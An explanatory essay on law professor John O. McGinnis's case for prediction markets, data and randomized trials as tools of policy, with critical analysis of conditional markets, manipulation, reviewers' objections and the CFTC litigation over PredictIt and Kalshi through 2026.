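# John O. McGinnis on prediction markets and forecasting as tools of policy

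## How McGinnis came to prediction markets, 2003 to 2011

John O. McGinnis is an American professor of constitutional law who argues that governments should judge policies by evidence of their effects. He would gather that evidence from open data, experiments and prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out according to a future event, so anyone can read the price as a forecast. McGinnis made this case in a 2006 essay and most fully in a book, *Accelerating Democracy* (2013). From the start, he has tied his argument to the growing power of computers.

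McGinnis holds the George C. Dix chair at Northwestern University and, according to Northwestern Law's *John O. McGinnis*, served from 1987 to 1991 in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. He took up technology early in his constitutional work. McGinnis (2001), in *The Symbiosis of Constitutionalism and Technology*, argued that the basic problems of government stay the same because human nature does, but that technology changes people's surroundings so much that the forms of government may have to change too. He later recommended prediction markets as one such change.

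### How a price becomes a forecast

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law this year and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 63 cents, the price implies about a 63% chance that the bill will pass. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% values the contract at 70 cents, so she expects to gain 7 cents on average by buying. A trader who thinks the chance is 55% would rather sell, since he gets 63 cents for something he thinks is worth 55. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. Someone who learns early that a key senator has switched sides can profit by trading on the news, and the trade moves the price.

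A prediction market's price is only an approximate forecast, because richer traders influence it more and traders who dislike risk bet less than their beliefs would justify. The forecast is less reliable in a thin market, which has few traders or little money. There, a single large order can move the price even if no one has learned anything new.

The early record was still good. Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *A new approach for regulating information markets*, reported that prices in the University of Iowa's political markets came closer to election results than polls did in 451 of 596 comparisons, and that markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales 15 times out of 16. ("Information market" is another name for a prediction market, and McGinnis uses it too.) McCarthy's 2007 law review comment, *Information Markets as Games of Chance*, takes one explanation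 from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: a committee member who speaks up gives the benefit to everyone else and bears the embarrassment alone if the others disapprove, while a trader keeps the profit and can stay anonymous.

Elections and printer sales suit prediction markets, though, because many people each know a little about them. Writing about Iowa, Einbinder (2006) pointed out that nobody has a formula for a presidential election, but each trader knows something about how some people will vote, and the price combines what they know. *Prediction Markets and Law* (2009), a note in the Harvard Law Review, concluded that markets do worst where a good forecast would be most valuable. Its hard cases, which include some of the things governments most want to predict, were secret events, events that depend on one person's whim, and unlikely catastrophes.

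### Hayek's prices and Hanson's bets

The theory behind this comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge spread among many people, none of whom holds all of it. In his example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, so tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Tens of thousands of users then economize, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. The rest don't need to know it, because they can tell from the price that they should use less tin.

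In the tin market, the information is a by-product of people buying tin. A prediction market trades contracts whose only use is to pay whoever judged the future better.

Hayek's views fit McGinnis's less neatly than this suggests. Hayek thought that knowledge of particular times and places could not enter into statistics, because statisticians must lump together things whose differences matter locally. McGinnis is a great believer in statistics. He uses "empiricism" to mean testing policies with data, statistics and experiments, and his 2006 essay puts betting markets beside it as a check. A Hayekian could defend using both because markets might catch some of what regressions leave out, but that isn't a reason to believe one over the other when they disagree.

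The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets for government. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) described a system he named "futarchy." Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact. Hahn and Tetlock describe this measure as national income adjusted for such things as lifespan, leisure and environmental assets. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise welfare. A proposed policy would become law when the markets clearly estimated that it would raise expected welfare.

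McGinnis stops well short of futarchy. His markets would inform elected governments, which would still make the decisions. In his 2013 *Comments on Draft 2013 Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs*, written to the White House, he asked agencies to adopt better methods of regulating. Hanson's position is closer to his than futarchy suggests, since Hanson also proposed purely advisory markets as a smaller first step. But the difference affects what can go wrong, because legislators can ignore an advisory market's good forecasts as well as its bad ones.

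### The Pentagon's market

The American government's first serious attempt to run a prediction market ended before trading began. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* traces it to 2000, when Michael Foster of the National Science Foundation persuaded DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research, to fund work on prediction markets. The resulting Policy Analysis Market was meant to forecast political and military trends in the Middle East. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) put the planned budget at $8 million through 2005.

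On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the Policy Analysis Market (Meirowitz and Tucker 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*). Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism." SpaceWar reported the remark and his complaint that John Poindexter, of the Iran-Contra scandal, oversaw the scheme. DARPA canceled its part the next day.

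Hanson blamed the cancellation on some unfortunate examples on the project's website, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat, which he told Nextgov some senators "spun to betting on terrorism." His account is only partly fair to the senators, because DARPA's own notice, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gave the purpose of the wider research as predicting terrorist attacks in order to prevent them. The project was canceled out of disgust at the subject of the bets, and nobody learned whether the prices would have been accurate.

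### The essay of 2006

McGinnis does not mention the affair in "Age of the Empirical," the essay he published three years later in *Policy Review*, a journal of the Hoover Institution. His markets there are respectable ones. Companies use them to guess which product lines will sell, and the betting site Tradesports had called the winner of every state on the eve of the 2004 presidential election. (That is a nice result, but most states are not close, so the feat amounts to getting a small number of contested states right.)

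The essay mainly argues that empirical social science was becoming easier to do, and markets play a supporting part. McGinnis cites Moore's law, which he takes to mean that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months, and infers that data and calculation, which empirical research had always lacked, would soon be abundant. He tells of a Chicago social scientist who, forty years earlier, reportedly needed a summer to run one regression on a mainframe. By 2006 a researcher could run scores of them on a laptop in a few hours. He therefore expected universities to hire more empiricists, who would check one another's work and over time agree on what policies do.

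McGinnis argues that facts can calm politics, though he grants David Hume's point that no fact by itself tells anyone what to value. He thinks most people in rich countries already want much the same things, such as prosperity, good schools and good health care, and argue mainly about how to get them. Facts can narrow that kind of argument. He makes an exception for abortion, where the dispute is about when life begins, which statistical analysis cannot settle.

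Partisans might manufacture studies of their own, so McGinnis proposes two checks on the experts. The first is blogs, where academics could expose the flaws in a bad study within days. The second is betting markets, where people could wager on growth or tax revenue if a particular tax cut passes and if it doesn't. The odds would provide a test of economists' claims about the tax cut. He credits Hanson with the idea that such markets make it harder for experts to hide behind peer review.

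His best evidence comes from research on crime. The economist Steven Levitt studied lawsuits over prison overcrowding, which freed prisoners for reasons unrelated to the crime rate, and found about 15 extra crimes for each prisoner released. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied terror alerts, which put more police on the streets for reasons also unrelated to ordinary crime. Their results suggested that 50% more police cut crime by roughly 15%. McGinnis thought such studies had already produced a consensus on punishment, and he expected one on education within a decade. On education, he cited Paul Peterson and William Howell, who studied privately funded voucher programs that had more applicants than places. They found significant gains for African American pupils who moved to private schools, and generally no significant gains for other groups.

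### What became of the consensus

McGinnis was forecasting two things, that researchers would converge and that politics would follow them.

Research on police did more or less converge. In 2018 Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, estimated that 10% more police means about 3.4% less violent crime and 1.7% less property crime, close to Klick and Tabarrok's ratio. Studies of prison disagreed. David Roodman's 2017 review, *The Impacts of Incarceration on Crime*, concluded that at current American levels, locking up more people probably has no net effect on crime. He and Levitt could both be right, because Levitt's data ended in the early 1990s, before the prison population peaked, and the next person a state imprisons may be less dangerous than those it already holds. In that case, Levitt's finding was true only for a time, and a consensus based on it would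 have lasted after it stopped being true.

The voucher result was shakier than the essay suggests. Alan Krueger and Pei Zhu had already reanalyzed the New York part of the experiment in 2004. When they included pupils who lacked earlier test scores and changed how the study classified children by race, the gain for Black pupils shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In 2018, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters, in *Free to Choose*, used admission lotteries in Louisiana's much larger voucher program and found that attending a private school lowered math scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, a very large drop. McGinnis had asked whether the early gains would last in larger programs and had called for bigger experiments to find out, but the bigger experiments that followed made the question harder to answer.

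His confidence that other researchers "constantly checked" results looks less justified. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies published in 2008, two years after McGinnis described a culture of ubiquitous checking. The share with statistically significant results fell from 97% in the original studies to 36% in the repeats. This failure rate does not carry over directly to evaluations of crime or school policy, but cheap computing plainly had not produced the checking by itself.

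The same project gave his other idea some support. Anna Dreber and colleagues, also in 2015, let researchers bet on whether particular studies in it would replicate. Market prices correctly predicted the results for 29 of 41 studies, or 71%, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people before trading. The sample was small, and the bets concerned experiments that would soon have a definite answer, but the test was close to what McGinnis had in mind when he wrote of betting as a check on experts.

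Politics did not follow. In *Political Polarization in the American Public*, the Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 92% of Republicans were to the right of the median Democrat on a scale of political values, up from 64% twenty years earlier. More data may even increase the division. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of numbers, telling some that it came from a skin cream trial and others that it came from a study of a gun ban. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately, but on the gun ban they split further along party lines than people who were bad with numbers. Replications have had mixed results, so I would not put much weight on this experiment alone.

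McGinnis's forecast of consensus has so far failed in American politics as a whole, though nobody can say how divided the country would be without the research. He acknowledged that "forces no one can now predict" might work against consensus.

### From facts to rules

The Hoover Institution essay ends with advice about law. Governments should publish their data in machine-readable form. They should leave policy to states and nations where they can, because researchers learn by comparing places with different laws. Europe could learn from the Baltic countries' flat taxes, for example, only if the European Union did not replace them with uniform taxes. Governments should also exempt blogs and political advertising from campaign finance rules so that findings reach voters.

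McGinnis's case for open data is the easiest to accept. His case for decentralization needs a qualification that he supplies elsewhere in the essay. He faults a teachers' union for comparing charter schools with ordinary schools, since the pupils who choose charters are not a random sample. States don't adopt laws at random either, so fifty different policies yield good evidence only when something like a lottery or a staggered start separates the effect of a law from other differences between states. Thirty-second advertisements will spread bad findings as readily as good ones.

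After a 2010 essay on artificial intelligence, "Accelerating AI," McGinnis returned to the legal question. *Laws for Learning in an Age of Acceleration* (2011) made a claim about which legal rules produce information. It appeared in the William & Mary Law Review's symposium on the changing role of government, *Constitutional Transformations*. The article made legal rules its subject, whereas in 2006 McGinnis had discussed them last, as help for a trend that computing was driving anyway. He stated the underlying idea in the Ripon Forum in 2013, writing that "[a] society's capacity for learning must match its capacity for change."

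On this view, a law does harm when it stops people from finding things out, and legislators seldom consider that harm. American gambling law was an example. McCarthy had warned in 2007 that doubt about whether prediction markets were legal could deter people from trying them. In 2008, 22 economists, including Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, asked the government in the journal *Science* to lift its "unnecessary" restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026).

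## The proposals of 2013 and the objections to them

The economists who wrote to *Science* wanted the government to stop obstructing prediction markets, but McGinnis also wanted it to help pay for them. In *Accelerating Democracy With Big Data* (2013), Northwestern University's press release for his book, he said the government should promote these markets instead of restricting them.

McGinnis's argument in *Accelerating Democracy* begins with the claim that technology now produces new weapons and eliminates jobs faster than before, so a government has less time to notice and correct a mistake. In *Creating a More Decentralized and Market Driven Democracy*, an article for the online magazine Law & Liberty, he wrote that democracy now has to be right "more often and more quickly."

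Fast change also weakens some of his evidence. A trial of a job training program may take five years, and by then employers may want different skills. McGinnis answers that markets make past research more useful, because traders who know the old results can bet on what will happen next.

The case for a subsidy rests on a standard idea in economics, that businesses supply too little of anything people can use without paying. McGinnis wrote in the Ripon Forum that information about policy is "the master public good," because a government that doesn't know which policies work can't provide defense or clean air well. Anyone can read a market's price for free, but the company running the market makes its money from traders, so it will list the subjects people enjoy betting on, which for most people don't include school reform.

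He also wanted Congress to post important bills online ten days before a vote, so that markets could open on them. Ten days is little time for traders to read a large bill, and a late amendment would leave them holding bets on an outdated text.

### Experiments with rules

The book's chapter *Experimenting with Democracy* adds random assignment to the decentralization and open data that McGinnis had recommended in 2006. If an agency doesn't know whether a regulation will make workers safer, it could impose the regulation on randomly chosen companies and compare their injuries with those at other companies. This avoids the problem with comparing states, which choose their laws for their own reasons.

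It may seem unfair to regulate one factory and spare its competitor because of a coin toss. McGinnis replies that politicians already try out policies on citizens, and learn less from it than they would from a randomized trial. His reply is persuasive while nobody knows whether the rule works, but less so once early results show that workers in the spared factories are getting hurt.

The law professors Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin had made a fuller case for randomized trials of laws in *Randomizing Law*. They wanted agencies, once they had some experience with trials, to publish "randomization impact statements" justifying decisions to adopt particular policies. They also thought that two parties that disagree about what a law will do may both accept a trial whose result decides the law's content, because each expects to win.

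McGinnis also continued to support leaving policy to the states, arguing in *Federalism as a Discovery Process and a Catalyst for Humility* (2013) that competition among them helps society discover even which legal rights let people flourish. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (2018), Wiseman and Owen doubted that states experiment as much as proponents of this view suppose. A state that tries something new bears the risk of failure, while other states can copy a success without taking that risk. The rigorous experiments in their case studies, which covered areas such as agriculture and welfare, were largely the work of federal agencies. This weakens McGinnis's argument for leaving policy to the states but supports his argument for having agencies run trials.

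### A market beside the comment period

McGinnis worked out his market proposal in most detail for federal regulations. Congress usually legislates in general terms and leaves an agency to write the detailed rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, then reviews the rule's costs and benefits. The agency also has to publish a draft and invite public comments. In his 2013 comments to the budget office, McGinnis complained that agencies learn little this way. He argued that ordinary people have no reason to write a comment, companies submit whatever analysis suits them, and the agency's own experts may be hoping for a job in the industry they regulate.

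He proposed a conditional market on the draft rule. Bets in such a market count only if a stated condition is met; otherwise the operator refunds them. Suppose the Federal Aviation Administration proposes a safety rule. Two contracts pay according to the number of deaths in air accidents over the next five years, one if the agency adopts the rule and the other if it doesn't. If the first price implies 40 deaths and the second 60, traders expect 20 fewer deaths with the rule than without it.

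Choosing which deaths to count is harder than it looks. McGinnis himself points out that an airline safety rule could raise fares and push travelers into cars, which are more dangerous than planes. A contract on air deaths would miss the added road deaths, while one on all travel deaths would include them. But roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so traders in the broader contract would be betting almost entirely on things unrelated to the rule.

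He expected regulatory markets to need special care, and asked the budget office to set up a unit to design them. He thought they might also need larger subsidies than markets on broader policies to attract enough traders. Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish later argued in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) that savers have little reason to join a market in which one person's gain is another's loss, and that gamblers prefer quick results. A five-year contract on an aviation rule would appeal to neither group, so the subsidy alone would have to attract professional traders.

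McGinnis also suggested barring anyone with a direct interest in the regulation from trading. That would remove the people most tempted to manipulate the price, but also many of those who know most, such as an airline that knows better than anyone what a new inspection will cost it. *Different Markets* (2026) recommends nearly the reverse for prediction markets in general: little or no regulation of informed trading as such, and significant regulation of manipulation. On Hayek's reasoning this seems the better starting point, though a regulator would have to distinguish informed airlines from manipulative ones when both may place the same bet.

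The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner doubted that the man on the street could add much to forecasts on scientific questions. McGinnis answered that it is often unclear who the experts are. His example was the economist Julian Simon, who bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over the 1980s, and won. McGinnis added that a layman can sometimes judge which experts are insular without understanding their subject. The bet shows that people in two fields can claim expertise on the same question, and a market lets both groups bet on it, though one bet on five metals doesn't show that economists forecast scarcity better than biologists.

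Finally, McGinnis wanted the unit to experiment with the markets themselves, perhaps running rival designs to see which predicted best. The unit would have trouble measuring their accuracy. If the agency adopts the aviation rule, the unit can eventually compare the forecast of deaths under the rule with the actual number, but it cannot check the forecast of deaths without the rule. It therefore cannot verify the difference between the two forecasts, which is what the agency needs.

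### Betting on officials' promises

In 2015 McGinnis extended the idea to politicians. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, had proposed in the New York Times that policymakers make predictions specific enough for others to check. They reported that both liberals and conservatives became more modest when they had to do this. In *Use Markets to Discipline Ideologues and Policy Makers*, published in Law & Liberty, McGinnis welcomed the proposal and suggested opening a betting market on each prediction, since policy experts can share biases. He repeated his tax cut example from 2006 and added the example of a market on growth and unemployment from 2017 to 2021 under a Democratic president and under a Republican one. PredictIt, a betting site permitted to operate in the United States, had so far offered bets only on who would win political contests.

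A Republican won the election used in the example, so an operator would have refunded the bets on a Democratic presidency. The remaining bets would have paid out based on a period that included the pandemic, when unemployment reached nearly 15%. A trader with an excellent understanding of Republican economic policy could have lost everything. The original price could still have been useful, since a sensible forecast can turn out wrong, but traders have less reason to study policy when the payout will depend mostly on luck.

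McGinnis thought conditional markets might also reduce partisanship. In *Combating Bias*, a blog post about the book, he cited cognitive scientists' findings that people become less biased when they have to consider the alternative. A market on a capital gains tax cut shows forecasts with and without the cut side by side, with no party's name attached. But people can ignore the price they dislike, and the participants in Dan Kahan's experiment made mistakes even with both columns of numbers in front of them.

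### Why a correct price can mislead

In a later essay for Law & Liberty, McGinnis wrote that before Congress passed a particular act, it would have been useful to have a market on what inflation would be if the act passed and if it failed. Inflation seems ideal for such a market because the government publishes figures every month and many traders follow them. The example also shows the main weakness of conditional markets, which would remain even if every trader were honest and well informed.

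Suppose the economy is equally likely to be hot, with 5% inflation, or cool, with 3%. The bill has no effect on inflation. Legislators worry about spending when inflation is high, so the bill has a 20% chance of passing if the economy is hot and an 80% chance if it is cool. Traders know these odds but don't yet know whether the economy is hot or cool.

Of 100 imaginary cases, 50 are hot, with 5% inflation, and 50 are cool, with 3%. The bill passes in 10 of the hot cases and 40 of the cool ones, so average inflation when it passes is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 3% = 3.4%. It fails in the other 40 hot cases and 10 cool ones, so average inflation when it fails is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 3% = 4.6%. The market therefore shows inflation 1.2 points lower if the bill passes, even though the bill has no effect on inflation.

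Both prices are correct forecasts, and 3.4% is the right estimate of inflation if the bill passes. But the gap between the prices doesn't measure the bill's effect, because passage is also a sign that the economy was already cool. Misreading the gap can even reverse the policy advice. If the bill raised inflation by a full point, the market would show 4.4% with the bill and 4.6% without it, and supporters could still claim that the bill lowers inflation.

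The size of the error depends on how much the vote will reveal that traders don't already know. If everyone knew the economy was hot, both prices would be 5% and the false benefit would disappear. A market that stays open until just before the vote should therefore do better than one that closes a month earlier, as long as legislators aren't acting on private briefings, which outsiders can't be sure of. Economists knew of this problem well before 2013. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz had listed separating correlation from causation among their "five open questions" about prediction markets, in a book that Hahn and Tetlock edited.

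Randomization could fix this problem. If a coin toss decided whether the bill passed, hot and cool economies would be equally common in both groups, and both prices would be 4%. Congress won't toss a coin over every spending bill, but it could in principle do so rarely. If it promised to decide one bill in twenty by lot, and the operator refunded all bets on the other nineteen, the prices would measure the effects of bills. But a trader's bet would then have only a 5% chance of counting, so the subsidy would have to be about twenty times larger to make the same research worthwhile.

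Random assignment works much better for McGinnis's factories than for Congress. An agency can randomly assign a safety rule to 200 of 400 plants, and traders can bet in advance on the difference in injuries between the two groups. All the bets are settled on that difference, and the operator doesn't have to refund anyone. The agency would get a forecast before the trial finished and could later check it against the result. Such a trial still can't measure effects that spread beyond the plants in it. Nor can anyone randomly assign a national tax rate, and the policies on which McGinnis most wanted markets, such as tax cuts and stimulus programs, mostly can't be tested this way.

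### Manipulation

Once officials pay attention to a price, someone may find it worth paying to move it. McGinnis replies that a false price attracts informed traders who bet against it. If a company pushes a contract from 50 cents to 60 without new evidence, others can sell at 60 and expect to profit, so the manipulator in effect increases the reward for accurate trading. Ana Polo Alonso, reviewing the book for the LSE Review of Books in 2013, understood him to have proved that prediction markets are "immune to manipulation."

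McGinnis made more modest claims to the White House. He conceded that a thin market on a regulation may be open to manipulation, and that the danger may be especially acute because so much money depends on regulations. But he argued that lobbyists already send agencies slanted predictions every day and lose nothing when the predictions fail, whereas a manipulator at least risks his stake.

A manipulator may need to risk only a small sum. Hanson designed a subsidized market in which the sponsor's software always offers to trade, at prices set by a formula, and the sponsor accepts a limited loss. If the sponsor is willing to lose up to about $69,000 on a yes-or-no question, moving the price from 50% to 60% costs about $22,300 in contracts. If the true chance is still 50%, the manipulator wins about $18,200 half the time and loses the $22,300 the other half, for an average loss of roughly $2,000.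 An industry facing a $100 million rule would hardly notice that loss. A trader who pushes the price back can expect to earn the same $2,000, which may not be enough to make him study the rule. The manipulator's average loss and the trader's expected gain both grow in proportion to the subsidy, so McGinnis was right to ask for larger subsidies.

Conditional markets also refund all bets if the policy is rejected, which can make manipulation costless. Suppose an industry bets heavily that a rule will save few lives, the price falls, and the agency drops the rule as a result. The operator refunds everyone, so the industry loses nothing and the traders who bet against it earn nothing. *Information Markets* (2006), published in the Virginia Law Review, claims that clever market design can remove the fear of manipulation even when an agency decides against the policy. McGinnis's markets would be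 only advisory, which also helps, but the refund would matter more the more closely agencies followed the prices.

Experiments have supported both sides. In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in which some traders stood to gain from distorting the price. The other traders allowed for this, and the prices stayed as accurate as before. In 2013 Porter, with Cary Deck and Shengle Lin, gave manipulators more money and made misleading people their only aim. These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to gather information and fooled the observers who relied on it.

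In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities resisted manipulation better. Traders may correct prices faster when real money is at stake, but the pattern fits McGinnis's concession. A regulatory market would often have few traders and no outside forecast to compare with its price.

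Traders have also tried to manipulate markets on real elections. In *Election prediction markets* (2024), the economist Rajiv Sethi discusses two attempts, one for financial gain and the other apparently to keep up optimism about a candidate. He and David Rothschild had earlier studied the 2012 election and found that one trader on the betting site Intrade had placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks, and lost about $4 million. They couldn't establish the trader's motive. Barack Obama remained the favorite on Intrade, so the prices still showed the likely winner, but they were less useful to someone who needed to know whether his chance was 65% or 75%, the kind of difference that matters in weighing a regulation. Sethi nevertheless thought the American regulator was wrong to cite his work in support of a ban.

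Some traders distort prices without trying to deceive anyone. A company might insure itself against a rule that would hurt it by buying contracts that pay if the rule passes. In *Special interests are moving into prediction markets, and it's a problem*, Farmer and Goldenberg (2026) argue that such hedging, along with strategic bets, will make prices less reliable as forecasts, and they call for more transparency. Disclosure would be milder than McGinnis's bar on interested traders and would let the airline contribute what it knows. But disclosure wouldn't stop a company from changing the outcome itself, for instance by reporting fewer injuries when a contract depends on the number reported.

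### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers mostly liked the book's ambition. Christian Göbel wrote in the journal *Democratization* that if McGinnis is right, "the heyday of the social sciences lies right before us." Alonso thought prediction markets were McGinnis's most interesting idea and one that other books on the subject often overlooked. But she doubted that many people would trade without a much-publicized event like a presidential election, and noted that the markets were untested on questions with no clear set of answers. Her first objection is strong, because McGinnis's best evidence came from such events. He often pointed out that Iowa's market had forecast the candidates' vote shares in 2012 better than the polling average.

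The reviewer for Law & Liberty, in *Achieving Democracy with Technological Change*, called the long discussion of prediction markets an important contribution but wanted a more radical book. McGinnis accepts that government is big and will stay big, and asks how to run it better. The reviewer, a classical liberal, would have asked whether new technology allows a smaller one. He also disputed the claim that better facts will settle much, since nearly everyone wants both good schools and low taxes, and politics is about how much of one to give up for the other. A market could help by estimating how much an extra billion dollars would raise test scores. Voters would still have to decide whether the gain was worth the money, and McGinnis never claimed that a market price could settle that question.

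In *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates*, another reviewer, who worked in algorithmic trading, recommended the book as "a great primer" but disliked its chapter on artificial intelligence. He thought clean public data and good expert arguments should come first, and prediction markets later, with restrictions on who could take part. He also doubted that lawmakers would do any of this, because a government has few incentives to change itself. This objection applies especially to the 2015 proposal, because politicians who promise "strong growth" can claim success in almost any year and have little reason to promise 3% by a certain date, which would give the opposition something to bet against.

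## The legal obstacles and what followed their removal, 2010 to 2026

American law kept private companies from opening markets on bills and economic policy, which they could otherwise have done without waiting for politicians to adopt McGinnis's proposals. By 2022 he was treating the law as the main obstacle. Much of that legal barrier has since been removed, which gives some evidence of what people bet on once they are allowed to.

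### The law McGinnis objected to

Many states ban betting on elections. According to the federal government, a company escapes state gambling law if it sells its bets as financial contracts on an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), traces this arrangement to 1974, when Congress gave the agency exclusive jurisdiction over futures because differing state rules were hampering national markets. In 2010 Congress extended that jurisdiction to swaps, which it defined broadly enough to cover a payment that depends on whether an event with economic consequences happens. Lawyers call such a bet an event contract.

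The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also let the CFTC block an event contract if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or an activity that is illegal under federal or state law, and if the agency finds it contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the CFTC wrote a stricter rule, which barred exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of those subjects, without requiring a public-interest finding. Neither Congress nor the agency defined gaming.

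The CFTC had trouble deciding what prediction markets were for. In 2008 it asked the public whether contracts traded mainly to gather information served any public interest, received 31 comments and took no further action. In 2010 it approved contracts on a film's opening weekend revenue, and Congress banned box office contracts a month later. In April 2012 it stopped the exchange Nadex from listing contracts on who would win the presidency and Congress. It reasoned that gaming means gambling and that people gamble on elections, so election contracts are gaming. It also thought the economic effects of an election are too unpredictable for anyone to use such a contract as insurance.

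That November the CFTC sued Intrade, the Irish site on which someone had just lost about $4 million backing Mitt Romney. The suit concerned contracts on gold, currencies, economic statistics and acts of war, rather than elections. Intrade had sold these contracts to Americans without being a registered exchange, and its sister company had already ignored a 2005 order to stop. WGBH's *All Bets Are Off* (2012) reported that Intrade stopped serving American customers. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders "Prediction Market" Companies to Pay* (2018), a judge found that the two companies had let Americans trade 5,503 illegal contracts, and fined them $3 million. Contracts on economic statistics were among those McGinnis most wanted to use for judging policy, so the registration requirement, like the rule on gaming, mattered to his project.

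### McGinnis's complaint in 2022

A small market could avoid registration by getting a no-action letter, in which CFTC staff say they will not seek enforcement against it. The University of Iowa got one in 1992. PredictIt, which Victoria University of Wellington ran from New Zealand as a nonprofit research project, got one in 2014. Its letter limited each contract to 5,000 traders, each investing at most $850.

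In August 2022 the staff withdrew PredictIt's letter and told it to close its markets by February 2023. McGinnis responded that autumn with *Betting on the Future of Liberty*, an essay in Law & Liberty. He wrote as a customer who checked PredictIt instead of listening to pundits and had watched the Republicans' chances of winning the House fall right after the Supreme Court's abortion decision in *Dobbs*.

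The essay also gave a new reason for these markets. McGinnis argued that people need to plan in order to be free, and that Congress makes planning hard because it can change the law. A good forecast of who will control Congress helps people prepare. A company could also buy contracts that pay if a party that threatens its business wins, and use the winnings to adapt, much as farmers insure against bad weather. This insurance would be imperfect, because the payout would depend on which party won rather than on whether a harmful law passed. McGinnis also wanted contracts on the laws themselves, which would fit the risk better.

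He complained that the caps on bets made prices less accurate, and arithmetic supports him. If a contract costs 50 cents and a trader has worked out that the true chance is 60%, $850 buys her 1,700 contracts and an expected profit of $170, which won't pay for much research. If a long shot trades at 5 cents but should trade at 1, betting the full $850 against it earns even less, about $36 on average. PredictIt's two limits together held the total investment in any contract to $4.25 million, about what the Romney backer lost on Intrade alone.

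In July 2025 the CFTC accepted part of this. It removed the limit of 5,000 traders after PredictIt's lawyers reported academics' concern that the limit distorted the data by shutting new traders out of popular contracts. It also raised the cap on each trader to the limit on campaign contributions, then $3,500.

McGinnis's account of the law was less reliable. He quoted Congress as prohibiting any transaction that "relates to, or references" gaming and the other listed subjects, but those words come from the CFTC's 2011 rule. The mistake weakened his own case, because Congress had allowed the agency to block a contract only after finding it contrary to the public interest, and he could have argued that the rule went further than the statute. In 2026 the CFTC said that an automatic ban would violate the statute.

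He also wrote that the CFTC had declared a contract to be gaming if its "predominant use" is speculative. The phrase is Senator Dianne Feinstein's, from a short exchange on the Senate floor in 2010. But the CFTC did rely on legislative history in 2012 to revive an old test of whether a contract has an economic purpose, so his criticism had a basis. The agency now considers that reasoning incorrect.

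McGinnis suggests in his essay that Kalshi, a company that wanted to offer contracts on control of Congress, was hoping for a no-action letter. Kalshi didn't need one because it was a registered exchange. Such an exchange can certify that a new contract is legal and list it the next business day, unless the CFTC steps in. McGinnis was wrong about the procedure but right that Kalshi's plans depended on the agency.

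### The courts and the change of policy

McGinnis doubted that PredictIt could win in court, since agencies can usually decline to prosecute, or reverse that decision, without giving reasons. He also thought PredictIt lacked the money for a full legal fight, but it fought the case for nearly three years and won.

In the withdrawal letter, the CFTC (2022) had given one sentence of explanation, that the university had not complied with the terms, without naming a violation. Justia's *Clarke v. CFTR* (2023) summarizes the decision of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which held that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary and capricious because the agency had given no reasons. The vote was two to one. The agency had by then produced some, and Courthouse News reported that it objected to markets on the number of Ebola cases in the United States and the number of Donald Trump's tweets.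 The court dismissed these as explanations invented after the fact. (The Ebola market was probably more useful to a government than most of what PredictIt was allowed to list.)

His doubt was still reasonable when he wrote. The judges acknowledged breaking with longstanding positions, according to Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators*. The case ended in July 2025 with a final judgment that, by PredictIt's own account (2025), bars the CFTC from closing the market over its current structure and features. Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025) reports that PredictIt's operator won a license to run a full exchange that September.

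Kalshi's case mattered more because the company could take much larger bets. Kalshi certified its contracts on control of Congress in June 2023, and the CFTC blocked them in September on the grounds that they involved gaming and an activity illegal under many states' laws. A year later Judge Jia Cobb threw out that order. She ruled that the contracts involved neither, so she did not decide whether they were against the public interest. McGinnis had said that political predictions should fall entirely outside the prohibition, and the court agreed on election contracts. The CFTC appealed, then dropped the appeal in May 2025.

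By then the agency was reversing its position. In 2024 it had proposed a blanket ban on contracts in the listed categories. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026 and offered a new one in June. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*, the new proposal defines gaming as recreation governed by rules, with measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. That definition excludes elections. The CFTC also proposed to count a contract's usefulness in gathering information as part of the public interest, which is close to McGinnis's argument that these markets have public benefits beyond insurance.

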